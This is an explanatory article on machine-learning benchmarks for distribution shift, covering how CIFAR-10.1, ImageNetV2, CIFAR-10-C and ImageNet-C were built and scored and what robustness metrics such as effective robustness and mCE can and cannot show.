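# Benchmarks for distribution shift: what CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C, HANS and OGBN-Arxiv can and cannot show about robustness

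## Distribution shift and the five test sets

Researchers usually train a machine-learning model on one collection of examples and test it on other examples from the same collection. In use, the model receives data from elsewhere, such as a different year, camera or style of writing. Distribution shift is the difference between a model's training data and the data it receives later, and it often lowers accuracy. Researchers often study this drop with five public test sets: CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C, HANS and OGBN-Arxiv.

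CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is 32 pixels square and belongs to one of ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. VGG and ResNet networks, two widely used designs, classify about 93% of the test images correctly. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) gathered about 2,000 more images from the same pool, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The same networks scored about 85% on this new set, now known as CIFAR-10.1. Sampling error cannot explain the eight-point drop, because the margin of error for a model with 90% accuracy on 2,000 images is little more than one point either way. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to a small distribution shift that occurred despite their care.

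A distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of an input x, such as a photograph, and its correct label y. The training set and the ordinary test set are samples from a source distribution P, while the shifted test set is a sample from another distribution Q. Source accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out data from P, and shifted accuracy is the share on data from Q. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses the common alternative names, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The accuracy gap is source accuracy minus shifted accuracy. One of the VGG networks had a source accuracy of 93.6% and a shifted accuracy of 85.3%, a gap of 8.3 points.

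An accuracy gap between the original and shifted test sets shows a weakness in a model only if a perfect classifier would do equally well on both. If a test image is so foggy that nobody could recognise the object, the lost accuracy is due more to the image than to the model. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) therefore concentrates on shifted sets whose labels people have carefully reviewed.

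### What can change

The probability of a pair factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The usual classification of shifts depends on which factor moves and which stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes while P(y | x), the relation between input and label, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but a pedestrian is still labeled a pedestrian.

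In label shift, the label frequencies P(y) change but the appearance of each class, P(x | y), does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, but in January it flags 5% of patients. Infected lungs look the same as before, but more patients have pneumonia. The true rate may well be above 5%, since a model trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

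In concept shift, also called concept drift, P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen when classes depend on a frame of reference. For example, if salaries are labeled "high" or "low" relative to the national median, applying another country's median to the same salaries changes many of the labels.

These kinds of shift are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Suppose that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and that 10% of everyone else does. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, about 0.9% of those who cough have it. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, that share rises to about 32%. Only the prevalence of pneumonia has changed, so this is label shift, but for a model whose only input is the cough, the relation between input and label is very different. Lipton and colleagues make the same point, without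 the numbers, to warn against assuming covariate shift by default.

The distinction matters most when estimating shifted accuracy without labels. Under pure concept shift, the inputs have the same distribution as before, so inspecting them cannot reveal that the correct labels have changed. More generally, Lipton and colleagues state that such estimation is impossible without some assumption about how P(x, y) changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which concerns software for tracking what students know, describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest of the three shifts to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what a classifier tries to learn.

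Shifts also differ in origin. Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has modified existing images to test robustness. For data in general, a natural shift comes from how, when or where people collected real data, and a synthetic shift comes from a program that alters data or generates new examples. The advantage of synthetic shifts is that researchers can define them exactly and apply them to any image. Natural shifts involve unspecified changes in scene, object type or lighting, which makes them harder to study but closer to the data a model receives in use.

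### The tasks and the test sets

The five test sets are based on four classification tasks, the first of which is CIFAR-10. In ImageNet, the task is to assign a larger photograph to one of 1,000 classes. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the standard version has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, with 50 validation images per class.

MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, is a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", for example. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took first sentences from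 ten genres of American English, including telephone calls and travel guides, and paid people to write a second sentence for each label. They collected about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training.

The last task, OGBN-Arxiv, is to assign each computer science paper to one of 40 subject areas. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) introduced the dataset, which contains 169,343 papers and 1,166,243 citations between them. A graph neural network (GNN) can use both the words of a paper and the papers linked to it.

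The shifted sets depart from these sources in different ways. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying 15 simulated corruptions, covering noise, blur, weather and digital damage, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five severities each. They also released CIFAR-10-C, in which Miller and colleagues count 19 corruptions, the standard 15 plus four more. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated HANS from sentence templates designed to catch models that rely on superficial overlap between the two sentences. OGBN-Arxiv splits its papers by date, with training papers up to 2017, validation papers from 2018, and test papers from 2019 or later. *TAGLAS* (2024), a survey of graph datasets with text, puts the test set at 48,603 papers.

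| Test set | Source data | What changed | Who or what changed it | Size | Classes | Random guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10 | New photographs of the same classes | Researchers choosing by hand | About 2,000 images | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 test images | Image quality | A program | 10,000 images in 75 versions (95 with the extra corruptions) | 10 | 10% |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation images | Image quality | A program | 50,000 images in 75 versions | 1,000 | 0.1% |
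| HANS | MNLI | Sentence structure; three labels became two | A program filling researchers' templates | 30,000 sentence pairs | 2 | 50% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | Papers up to 2017 | Publication date | The passage of time | 48,603 papers | 40 | 2.5% |

The shifts in CIFAR-10.1 and OGBN-Arxiv are natural, while those in the other three sets are synthetic. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C come close to pure covariate shift, because their corruptions change the pixels but not the labels or class frequencies. HANS also changes the label frequencies, since half of its pairs are entailments, compared with about a third in MNLI. OGBN-Arxiv may well combine all the kinds of shift, because vocabulary changes, some subjects grow faster than others, and authors may start to file similar papers under a different heading.

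The last column shows the accuracy of guessing each class with equal probability, which varies enough to make raw comparisons between test sets risky. An accuracy of 50% is far above chance on ImageNet-C but no better than chance on HANS. The baseline also differs between MNLI and HANS. On MNLI, a model that always gives the most common label scores about 36%. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment", and a model that gives the same answer to every pair scores 50%.

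OGBN-Arxiv comes with no held-out data from the source distribution, because all its papers from the training years are in the training set. To measure source accuracy, a researcher must either hold out some of those papers from training or use the 2018 validation papers, which are already somewhat shifted from the training data.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Papers on distribution shift call a model robust for three different reasons. The first is high shifted accuracy, which is accuracy on the changed examples. The second is a small accuracy gap, which is the drop from source accuracy to shifted accuracy. The third and most demanding is shifted accuracy above what the model's source accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues call this difference effective robustness. The prediction comes from a line fitted to models with no special training for robustness.

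Three hypothetical models illustrate how much these claims can differ. Suppose that an ordinary model's expected accuracy on some shifted test set is 25 points plus half its source accuracy.

| Model | Source accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Accuracy gap | Expected shifted accuracy | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 70% | +2 |
| B | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 55% | −1 |
| C | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 65% | +5 |

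Model A has the highest accuracy on the shifted test set, model B has the smallest gap between original and shifted accuracy, and model C exceeds its expected shifted accuracy by the most. An author could truthfully call any of them the most robust.

The gap between original and shifted accuracy is the easiest of these measures to do well on without being robust. A model that guesses at random on CIFAR-10 scores about 10% before and after any shift, so its gap is zero. But a model can also have high shifted accuracy just because it is good at the original task. Taori and colleagues compare a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust, although its shifted accuracy is one point lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich also use separate scores for error on corrupted images and for how much error rises from clean images to corrupted ones.

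On some test sets, the gap depends heavily on source accuracy. In the CIFAR-10.1 experiment, models with a source accuracy below 86% lost between 12 and 15 points, while the best model lost about 4. High shifted accuracy and a small gap therefore tend to go together there, and neither shows whether a new training method has done more than improve accuracy on CIFAR-10. Effective robustness measures this, though its value depends on which ordinary models are used to fit the line. Shifted accuracy is usually the figure that matters when choosing a model to deploy, provided that the test set resembles the data the model will receive.

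### Checkpoints and rank correlation

The models being compared can share the same design. Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. Miller and colleagues, for example, tested networks after every epoch, or full pass through the training data. In *TopoGeoScore*, Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026) address the practical problem of choosing between checkpoints or training runs with similar source accuracy when no labels from the shifted data exist yet. They propose a score for ranking the candidates and test it on ImageNet-C, HANS, OGBN-Arxiv and shifts of CIFAR-10.

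Researchers often judge such a score by how well its ranking agrees with the ranking by true shifted accuracy. Spearman correlation measures this agreement on a scale from −1, for exactly opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. The invented example below uses source accuracy as the score.

| Checkpoint | Source accuracy | Rank | Shifted accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 88% | 4 | 70% | 4 |
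| Epoch 20 | 91% | 3 | 74% | 3 |
| Epoch 30 | 93% | 2 | 79% | 1 |
| Epoch 40 | 94% | 1 | 76% | 2 |

With no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here n is 4 and two checkpoints differ by one rank each, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Despite the correlation of 0.8, picking the checkpoint with the best source accuracy gives a shifted accuracy of 76% when 79% was available. If the two weakest checkpoints had swapped places instead, the correlation would still be 0.8, but the same selection rule would have picked the best checkpoint. High correlations are also common by chance in short lists. Four items have 24 possible orders, and four of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a random ranking does at least this well one time in six.

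## Collecting a second test set: CIFAR-10.1

A test set gives a fair estimate of accuracy only if nobody has used it to make choices. By 2018, researchers had spent almost ten years comparing models on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and keeping the designs and settings that scored well. Some may have scored well only by luck on those particular images, in which case the published accuracies were too high. Recht and colleagues collected CIFAR-10.1 to find out how severe this problem, called test-set overfitting, was.

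A lower score on new images does not prove overfitting, however. In a follow-up that repeated the exercise for a larger dataset, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop into three parts. In terms of accuracy A, with old test set S from distribution P and new test set S′ from distribution Q, the split is:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(P)] + [A(P) − A(Q)] + [A(Q) − A(S′)]

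The brackets contain, in order, test-set overfitting, the effect of distribution shift, and sampling error in the new set. An experiment measures only the left-hand side. If the new images came from exactly the old distribution, the middle bracket would be zero and any large drop would have to come from overfitting. Recht and colleagues therefore followed the original procedure closely.

### Choosing the images

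CIFAR-10 suited this plan because its source still held unused pictures. Krizhevsky describes CIFAR-10 in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* as a labeled subset of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures. Its makers had entered about 75,000 nouns into search engines and filed the results under each noun. Many of the pictures do not show what their noun names, so the CIFAR-10 team paid students to pick out ones that do.

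Recht and colleagues first traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword, which was easy because each had an exact copy in Tiny Images. The keywords mattered because the most common one in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a set full of ordinary airliners would have been a different test. They took the 25 most common keywords in each class, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10.

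Two of them then acted as the original student annotator and checker. The annotator looked through the existing CIFAR-10 images for each keyword, then chose similar ones from the unused pictures, about 9,000 in total. The checker threw out images that were unclear or broke the original labeling rules. From the remaining images, they drew a random sample with the same mix of keywords as CIFAR-10. They replaced near-duplicates, both within the new set and between it and CIFAR-10, until no near-duplicates were left. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was complete, so that no model could influence its contents.

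The set is small partly because the researchers chose to limit its size. Some keywords had few good pictures left, and a larger sample would have forced them to accept more doubtful ones. "Alley cat" was the only keyword for which they had to search every remaining picture.

TensorFlow's dataset catalogue offers two versions of CIFAR-10.1. The main published results are based on v4, which has 2,021 images. Only 8% of them are ships, because the 25-keyword limit left out many of CIFAR-10's ships. The other version, v6, uses up to 50 keywords per class and has 2,000 images, exactly 200 per class. Most models score slightly higher on v6, by less than a point, so a half-point difference between two papers may come from their using different versions.

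### Thirty models on the new images

Recht and colleagues tested 30 models, from older methods with about 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 to the best networks of the day with 97%. All of them did worse on the new images. In this selection, the second-to-last column comes from the line discussed below, and the last column is each model's new error rate divided by its old one.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | New accuracy predicted by the line | Error multiplied by |
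|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 | 91.8% | 2.4 |
| Shake-Shake | 97.0% | 91.4% | 5.6 | 91.6% | 2.8 |
| DARC | 96.6% | 89.5% | 7.1 | 91.0% | 3.1 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 89.8% | 2.5 |
| VGG-16 | 93.6% | 85.3% | 8.3 | 86.1% | 2.3 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 86.0% | 2.3 |
| AlexNet | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13.1 | 67.3% | 1.7 |

The models' ranking hardly changed. The best model stayed first, and no model moved more than four places. Some techniques helped more on the new test set than on the old one. Cutout, which hides a random patch of each training image, added 0.12 percentage points to Shake-Shake's accuracy on CIFAR-10 but about 1.5 points on the new images.

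A straight line describes the results well. With accuracies in percent, it is:

new accuracy = 1.62 × original accuracy − 65.51

A model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should therefore score 1.62 × 95 − 65.51, or about 88.4%, on CIFAR-10.1. A model with 90% should score about 80.3%, so a five-point difference on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about eight points on CIFAR-10.1. In 2019, Recht and colleagues refitted the line to 34 models, including one that fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, and got a slope of 1.69 and an intercept of −72.7. Later work found similar trends on many other distribution shifts.

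The line summarizes these models and may not hold beyond them. If extended to 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, it gives 96.5% on CIFAR-10.1, but nothing suggests that a perfect classifier would misclassify 3.5% of correctly labeled images.

### What the slope says about overfitting

Years of competition on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images produced models that really were better. The newer models' advantage grew on the new images, and the slope was above 1. Shake-Shake with Cutout, for example, beats ResNet-110 by 3.6 points on the old set and by 7.8 on the new one. If much of the progress had come from tuning models to the old test images, the advantage should have shrunk, because newer models had more tuning behind them.

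This argument rules out severe overfitting but not every kind. Recht and colleagues concede that reusing a test set might cost all models about the same number of points, which would leave the slope unchanged. Rewriting the 2018 line in terms of error rates shows where such a loss could hide:

new error = 1.62 × old error + 3.5 points

The constant is the same for every model. It could come from overfitting that affects all the models equally, or just from a group of new images that nearly all of them get wrong.

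A harder test set would also produce a slope above 1. Recht and colleagues give the example of a test set made of easy and hard images, where every model is, say, four times as likely to err on a hard one. If the new set has a larger share of hard images, all error rates rise by the same factor, which equals the slope. They offer this only as an illustration, and the data do not fit it exactly, since AlexNet's error grew by a factor of 1.7 and DARC's by 3.1. But it does show a limit of the slope argument. Nobody knows what slope the shift alone would have produced, so mild overfitting could have reduced a steeper slope to 1.62.

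Cross-validation gives more direct evidence. Recht and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images as a new test set, moved the old test images into the training data, and retrained three models. They did this five times, with a different fifth each time. VGG scored between 93.5% and 94.0%, and Shake-Shake with Cutout between 97.2% and 97.4%, about the same as on the official test set. If the official scores had been inflated by several points, the scores on the new test sets should have been lower. The check is imperfect because researchers also watch training accuracy when they tune a model, so the training images have had some influence on model design too.

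### Other explanations for the drop

Since sampling error cannot explain the drop and overfitting probably explains little of it, Recht and colleagues tested several other candidates.

One was leakage between CIFAR-10's own training and test sets. About 800 of the 10,000 test images are near-duplicates of training images, and most models get nearly all of these right. If a model has 93% accuracy overall and 100% on the duplicates, its accuracy x on the other 92% of images satisfies 0.93 = 0.92x + 0.08, so x is about 92.4%. The duplicates inflate its score by only about 0.6 points.

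The old training settings were another possible explanation for the drop. The researchers tried 175 combinations of learning rate, dropout and weight decay for a VGG network, and the best raised its accuracy on the new set from 85.3% to 85.8%. Balancing the classes, as in v6, raised the same network's accuracy by 0.35 points. Even if all three effects added up, they would explain about 1.5 points of the network's 8.3-point drop.

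The remaining explanation is the new images. They might be harder, so that any model would do worse on them, or they might differ from the original images, so that a model trained on images like them would do well.

The evidence on whether the new images are harder is mixed. Recht and colleagues found that the new images every model got wrong were all recognisable and correctly labeled. Because they had chosen these images themselves, they also asked nine graduate students to label roughly the hardest 5% of each test set, ranked by how many models failed on each image. The students saw 500 old images and 115 new ones in random order. Four did better on the old images and five on the new ones, and their average accuracy was 0.8 points higher on the new ones. So the hardest new images were no harder for people than the hardest old ones. But the test is small, and it leaves out the other 95%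 of each set, where a modest rise in difficulty could also lower models' accuracy by several points.

Two experiments tested whether the new images differed in kind from the original ones. In one, Recht and colleagues added 1,010 of the new images to the training set and tested a VGG network on the remaining 1,011. Its accuracy was 85.1% and 85.4% on two random splits, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. This is weak evidence against a difference, because the new images made up only 2% of the training data. In the other, reported in 2019, they trained networks to tell which of the two test sets an image came from. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. The two sets therefore seem to have no obvious visual difference, though 3,200 training images may have been too few for the networks to learn a subtle one.

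Recht and colleagues could not rule out a difference in how people chose the images. Deciding whether a blurry picture shows a cat clearly enough is partly a matter of judgment, and their two annotators may have been slightly more lenient than the original students. They could not test this because CIFAR-10 has no record of how clear each image seemed to the people who chose it.

### ImageNetV2 and the problem of noisy selection

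Such a test was possible with ImageNet because its creators had shown candidate images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and kept those that enough workers matched to the intended class. Recht and colleagues did the same with about 208,000 newer pictures from the photo site Flickr. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers also mixed in some original validation images to measure the selection frequencies of those images.

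They built three test sets of 10,000 images each from this pool. For the main one, now usually called ImageNetV2, they tried to match the original selection frequencies class by class. If 40% of the original goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, so would four of the ten new goldfish images. They also reviewed every image themselves and replaced the wrong ones.

| Test set | Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
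|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency (ImageNetV2) | Same spread of frequencies as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. On ImageNetV2, every model lost between 11 and 14 points, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.11. When the researchers kept only the clearest pictures, however, the same models did slightly better than on the original set. All three sets contain correctly labeled photographs from the same source. Changing only the selection rule moved average accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks when AlexNet and models with similar accuracy are excluded.

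This supports the idea that small differences in human selection caused the drop on CIFAR-10.1. But ImageNetV2's images should have been at least as easy as the original's, because their average selection frequency was slightly higher.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching failed because the frequencies were noisy. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would select a picture. The original images had already passed a quality check, while the Flickr pool contained many poor ones. If a Flickr picture and an original image both get 75%, the Flickr picture is more likely to have scored that high by chance, and its true frequency is probably lower.

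Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins to rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip each coin ten times and discard any fair coin that lands tails, the remaining fair coins have the same record as the rigged ones. But if you flip them ten more times, nearly all the fair coins will land tails at least once.

They also calculate the size of the bias in a simplified case. Suppose that true frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on α and β, and that the original images follow the same curve with α increased by 1. If n workers judge each picture, a share n / (n + α + β) of the matched set has the intended distribution, and the rest is distributed like the unfiltered pool. Adding workers shrinks the rest but never removes it. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the intended share is 10/14, or 71%, which leaves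 29% equivalent to random pictures from the pool.

To measure the real bias, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image from both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new set, which had appeared two points higher, was more than four points lower. They also reanalysed the earlier data and found that using five workers per image instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as their theory predicts.

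Finally, they estimated how well models would do on ImageNetV2 if its true frequencies matched the original's. Reweighting by the new measurements cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise brought it to 4.6, and a full statistical model of the noise brought it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The last figure depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, but even the crudest estimate removes half the gap.

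This changes how to interpret the ImageNet result more than it refutes it. Recht and colleagues had already attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and Engstrom and colleagues explain how such images got in despite the matching. The models still failed on thousands of correctly labeled photographs, but the result no longer shows that they lost 11.7 points on images that were just as clear to people.

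People can label the harder images accurately when they have time and training. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues had five trained people label images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Their accuracy was about the same on both sets, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2. A low selection frequency therefore means that casual workers often passed over an image, which may still be identifiable. The part of the drop that comes from selection can still reveal a weakness in the models.

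The size of the correction does not carry over to CIFAR-10.1, because Recht and colleagues matched that set by keyword, which they knew exactly, rather than by a noisy score. But they also chose from a pool with many poor images, so any borderline image they accepted was likely to be less clear than a typical CIFAR-10 image. Measuring how much of the eight-point drop this explains would require repeated judgments of each image.

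### CIFAR-10.2 and the loss of Tiny Images

Lu, Nott and colleagues took up the remaining question in a 2020 workshop paper, *Harder or Different?*, and built another dataset for it, CIFAR-10.2. According to Miller and colleagues, they again followed the original process and drew on Tiny Images, but used different annotators than CIFAR-10.1 had. The dataset's GitHub page, modestyachts' *CIFAR 10.2*, lists 2,000 test images and 10,000 training images.

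The training images in CIFAR-10.2 allow a cleaner comparison than mixing 1,010 new images into 50,000 old ones. A researcher can train one model on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on the 10,000 from CIFAR-10.2, then test each on its own dataset's test set, so that neither faces a shift. If the CIFAR-10.2 model does worse, the new images are harder. If the models do equally well on their own test sets but worse on each other's, the new images are different but not harder.

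A lower score on CIFAR-10.2 may also reflect wrong labels. *Deephys* (2023), which presents a tool for inspecting individual units in a neural network, reports accuracy about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10. The units responded to almost the same features in both sets, such as dogs or planes, but CIFAR-10.2 contained many more mislabeled and difficult images. A correct answer to a mislabeled image counts as an error, so that part of the drop doesn't reflect a weakness in the model.

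Collecting another test set from Tiny Images is now hard to justify. Its creators withdrew the dataset in 2020 because its keywords included slurs and some of its images were offensive, and they asked others to delete their copies. Researchers can still use CIFAR-10 and the two smaller sets, but new images have to come from elsewhere, which adds a second shift to the one from human selection. CINIC-10, for example, has the same ten classes but takes its extra images from ImageNet, and Miller and colleagues treat it as a change of source. CIFAR-10.1 is therefore likely to stay at about 2,000 images, too few to separate models whose accuracies differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

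## How ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C are built and scored

A program makes every change to the images in ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, so we know exactly how they differ from the originals, which we don't for the photographs in CIFAR-10.1. ImageNet-C contains 75 altered versions of the ImageNet validation set, a total of 3.75 million test images.

### The 15 corruptions and the four extras

The corruptions fall into four groups. The noise group contains Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which scatters extreme colour values over the image, as bit errors can. The blur group contains defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur. Motion blur occurs when the camera moves quickly, and zoom blur occurs when it moves toward the object.

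The weather group contains snow, frost on the lens, fog and changes in brightness. The digital group contains changes in contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or shrinks small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made one extra corruption for each group, so that researchers could tune their methods without using the 15 test corruptions. The extras are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation, which makes colours stronger or weaker. Papers that count 19 corruptions, such as *SwordBench* (2026), include these four. Researchers can easily include them by accident, because a Python package on PyPI numbers all 19 in one series and identifies the last four as validation functions only in a note. An average over 19 types is not comparable with an average over 15, especially for a method tuned on the extras.

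### How the program makes noise, fog and compression

YAMLE, a machine-learning software library, contains an adapted copy of the original code, which shows each step.

To add Gaussian noise, the program divides every colour value by 255, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and adds a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. It then sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1, and multiplies by 255 again. The severity level determines the curve's standard deviation. At severity 5 on ImageNet, this is 0.38, or about 97 on the original scale of 0 to 255, and about a third of the random numbers are further than that from zero.

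Fog starts with a random cloud pattern from the diamond-square algorithm. The algorithm takes a coarse grid of points, fills each gap with the average of its neighbours plus a random amount, and repeats this on finer and finer grids with smaller and smaller random amounts. The program rescales the pattern F to run from 0 to 1 and combines it with the image x:

foggy image = (x + aF) · m / (m + a)

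Here a is the strength of the fog and m is the brightest value in the image. The final factor keeps the result within range, but it also lowers the image's contrast. If m is 1 and a is 3, the factor is 1/4, so the image keeps only a quarter of its contrast.

For JPEG compression, the program saves the image at a low quality setting and opens it again. JPEG describes each small block of pixels as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern. Lower quality means coarser rounding, which removes fine detail and leaves visible edges between blocks.

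| Setting | Images | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of Gaussian noise | ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Strength of fog (a) | ImageNet | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| JPEG quality | ImageNet | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |

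Severities 3 and 4 of ImageNet's fog have the same strength and differ only in texture, with patchier fog at 4.

### What a severity level means

Each corruption has five severity levels, which Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". They don't report calibrating the levels against human recognition, real photographs or a common drop in accuracy, so severity 3 of one corruption can be much harder than severity 3 of another. Averaged over the five levels, AlexNet, a network from 2012, misclassifies 56.5% of the images with altered brightness and 92.3% of those with impulse noise.

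Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) used a stricter procedure in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* They increased each distortion gradually from almost nothing. Their range began where an ordinary network's accuracy started to fall and ended where the distortion became visually disturbing to people.

Some images at severity 5, the highest level in ImageNet-C, are arguably no longer a fair test. *SwordBench* leaves out this level because the corruption often hides the object. The standard score still counts errors on such images in full.

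The severity levels also differ in strength between the two datasets. CIFAR-10-C's strongest noise is weaker than ImageNet-C's second-weakest, and its strongest fog is the same strength as ImageNet-C's weakest. This is a reason not to treat CIFAR-10-C as a small copy of ImageNet-C, but it doesn't make CIFAR-10-C easier by any fixed amount, because small images have less detail to lose. In an earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) wrote that results on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

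### Hidden compression in ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every corruption includes some compression, and images in the JPEG category were compressed twice. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that models do significantly worse on the published files than on the same corruptions applied in memory, apparently because the compression adds artifacts.

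CIFAR-10-C's files store pixel values directly, so saving the images adds no extra compression. In the official release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each corruption's file starts with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 and ends with the same images at severity 5. All the corruptions share one label file.

Taori and colleagues tested the published and in-memory versions of ImageNet-C's corruptions separately, which brought their total to 38 corruption types. Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly recommend the published JPEGs so that everyone tests on identical images, according to the project's GitHub page, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*. TensorFlow generates its own copy with fixed randomness, and its developers have since changed the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing. A difference of a point or two between papers may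 come from the files rather than the models.

### Corruption error and mCE

Let E(c) be a model's error rate under corruption c, averaged over the five severities, and let E(clean) be its error rate on the unaltered images. The subscript "Alex" marks the same quantities for AlexNet. The scores are:

corruption error: CE(c) = E(c) / E_Alex(c)

mean corruption error: mCE = the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions

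relative corruption error: relative CE(c) = [E(c) − E(clean)] / [E_Alex(c) − E_Alex(clean)]

relative mCE = the average of relative CE(c) over the 15 corruptions

The published formulas add up the errors at the five severities instead of averaging them, which gives the same ratios. Lower is better on every score, and AlexNet gets 100% by definition.

ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of the ResNet design, has a clean error of 23.9%. Hendrycks and Dietterich give these results for it:

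| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | 104% |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82% | 107% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83% | 107% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89% | 126% |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 78% | 107% |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 80% | 110% |
| Snow | 86.7% | 78% | 101% |
| Frost | 82.7% | 75% | 97% |
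| Fog | 81.9% | 66% | 79% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 62% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71% | 89% |
| Elastic | 64.6% | 85% | 146% |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 77% | 111% |
| JPEG | 60.7% | 77% | 132% |

The 15 corruption errors in the table average 76.9% (1,153 / 15). The published mCE is 76.7%, and the two differ because the table's entries are rounded.

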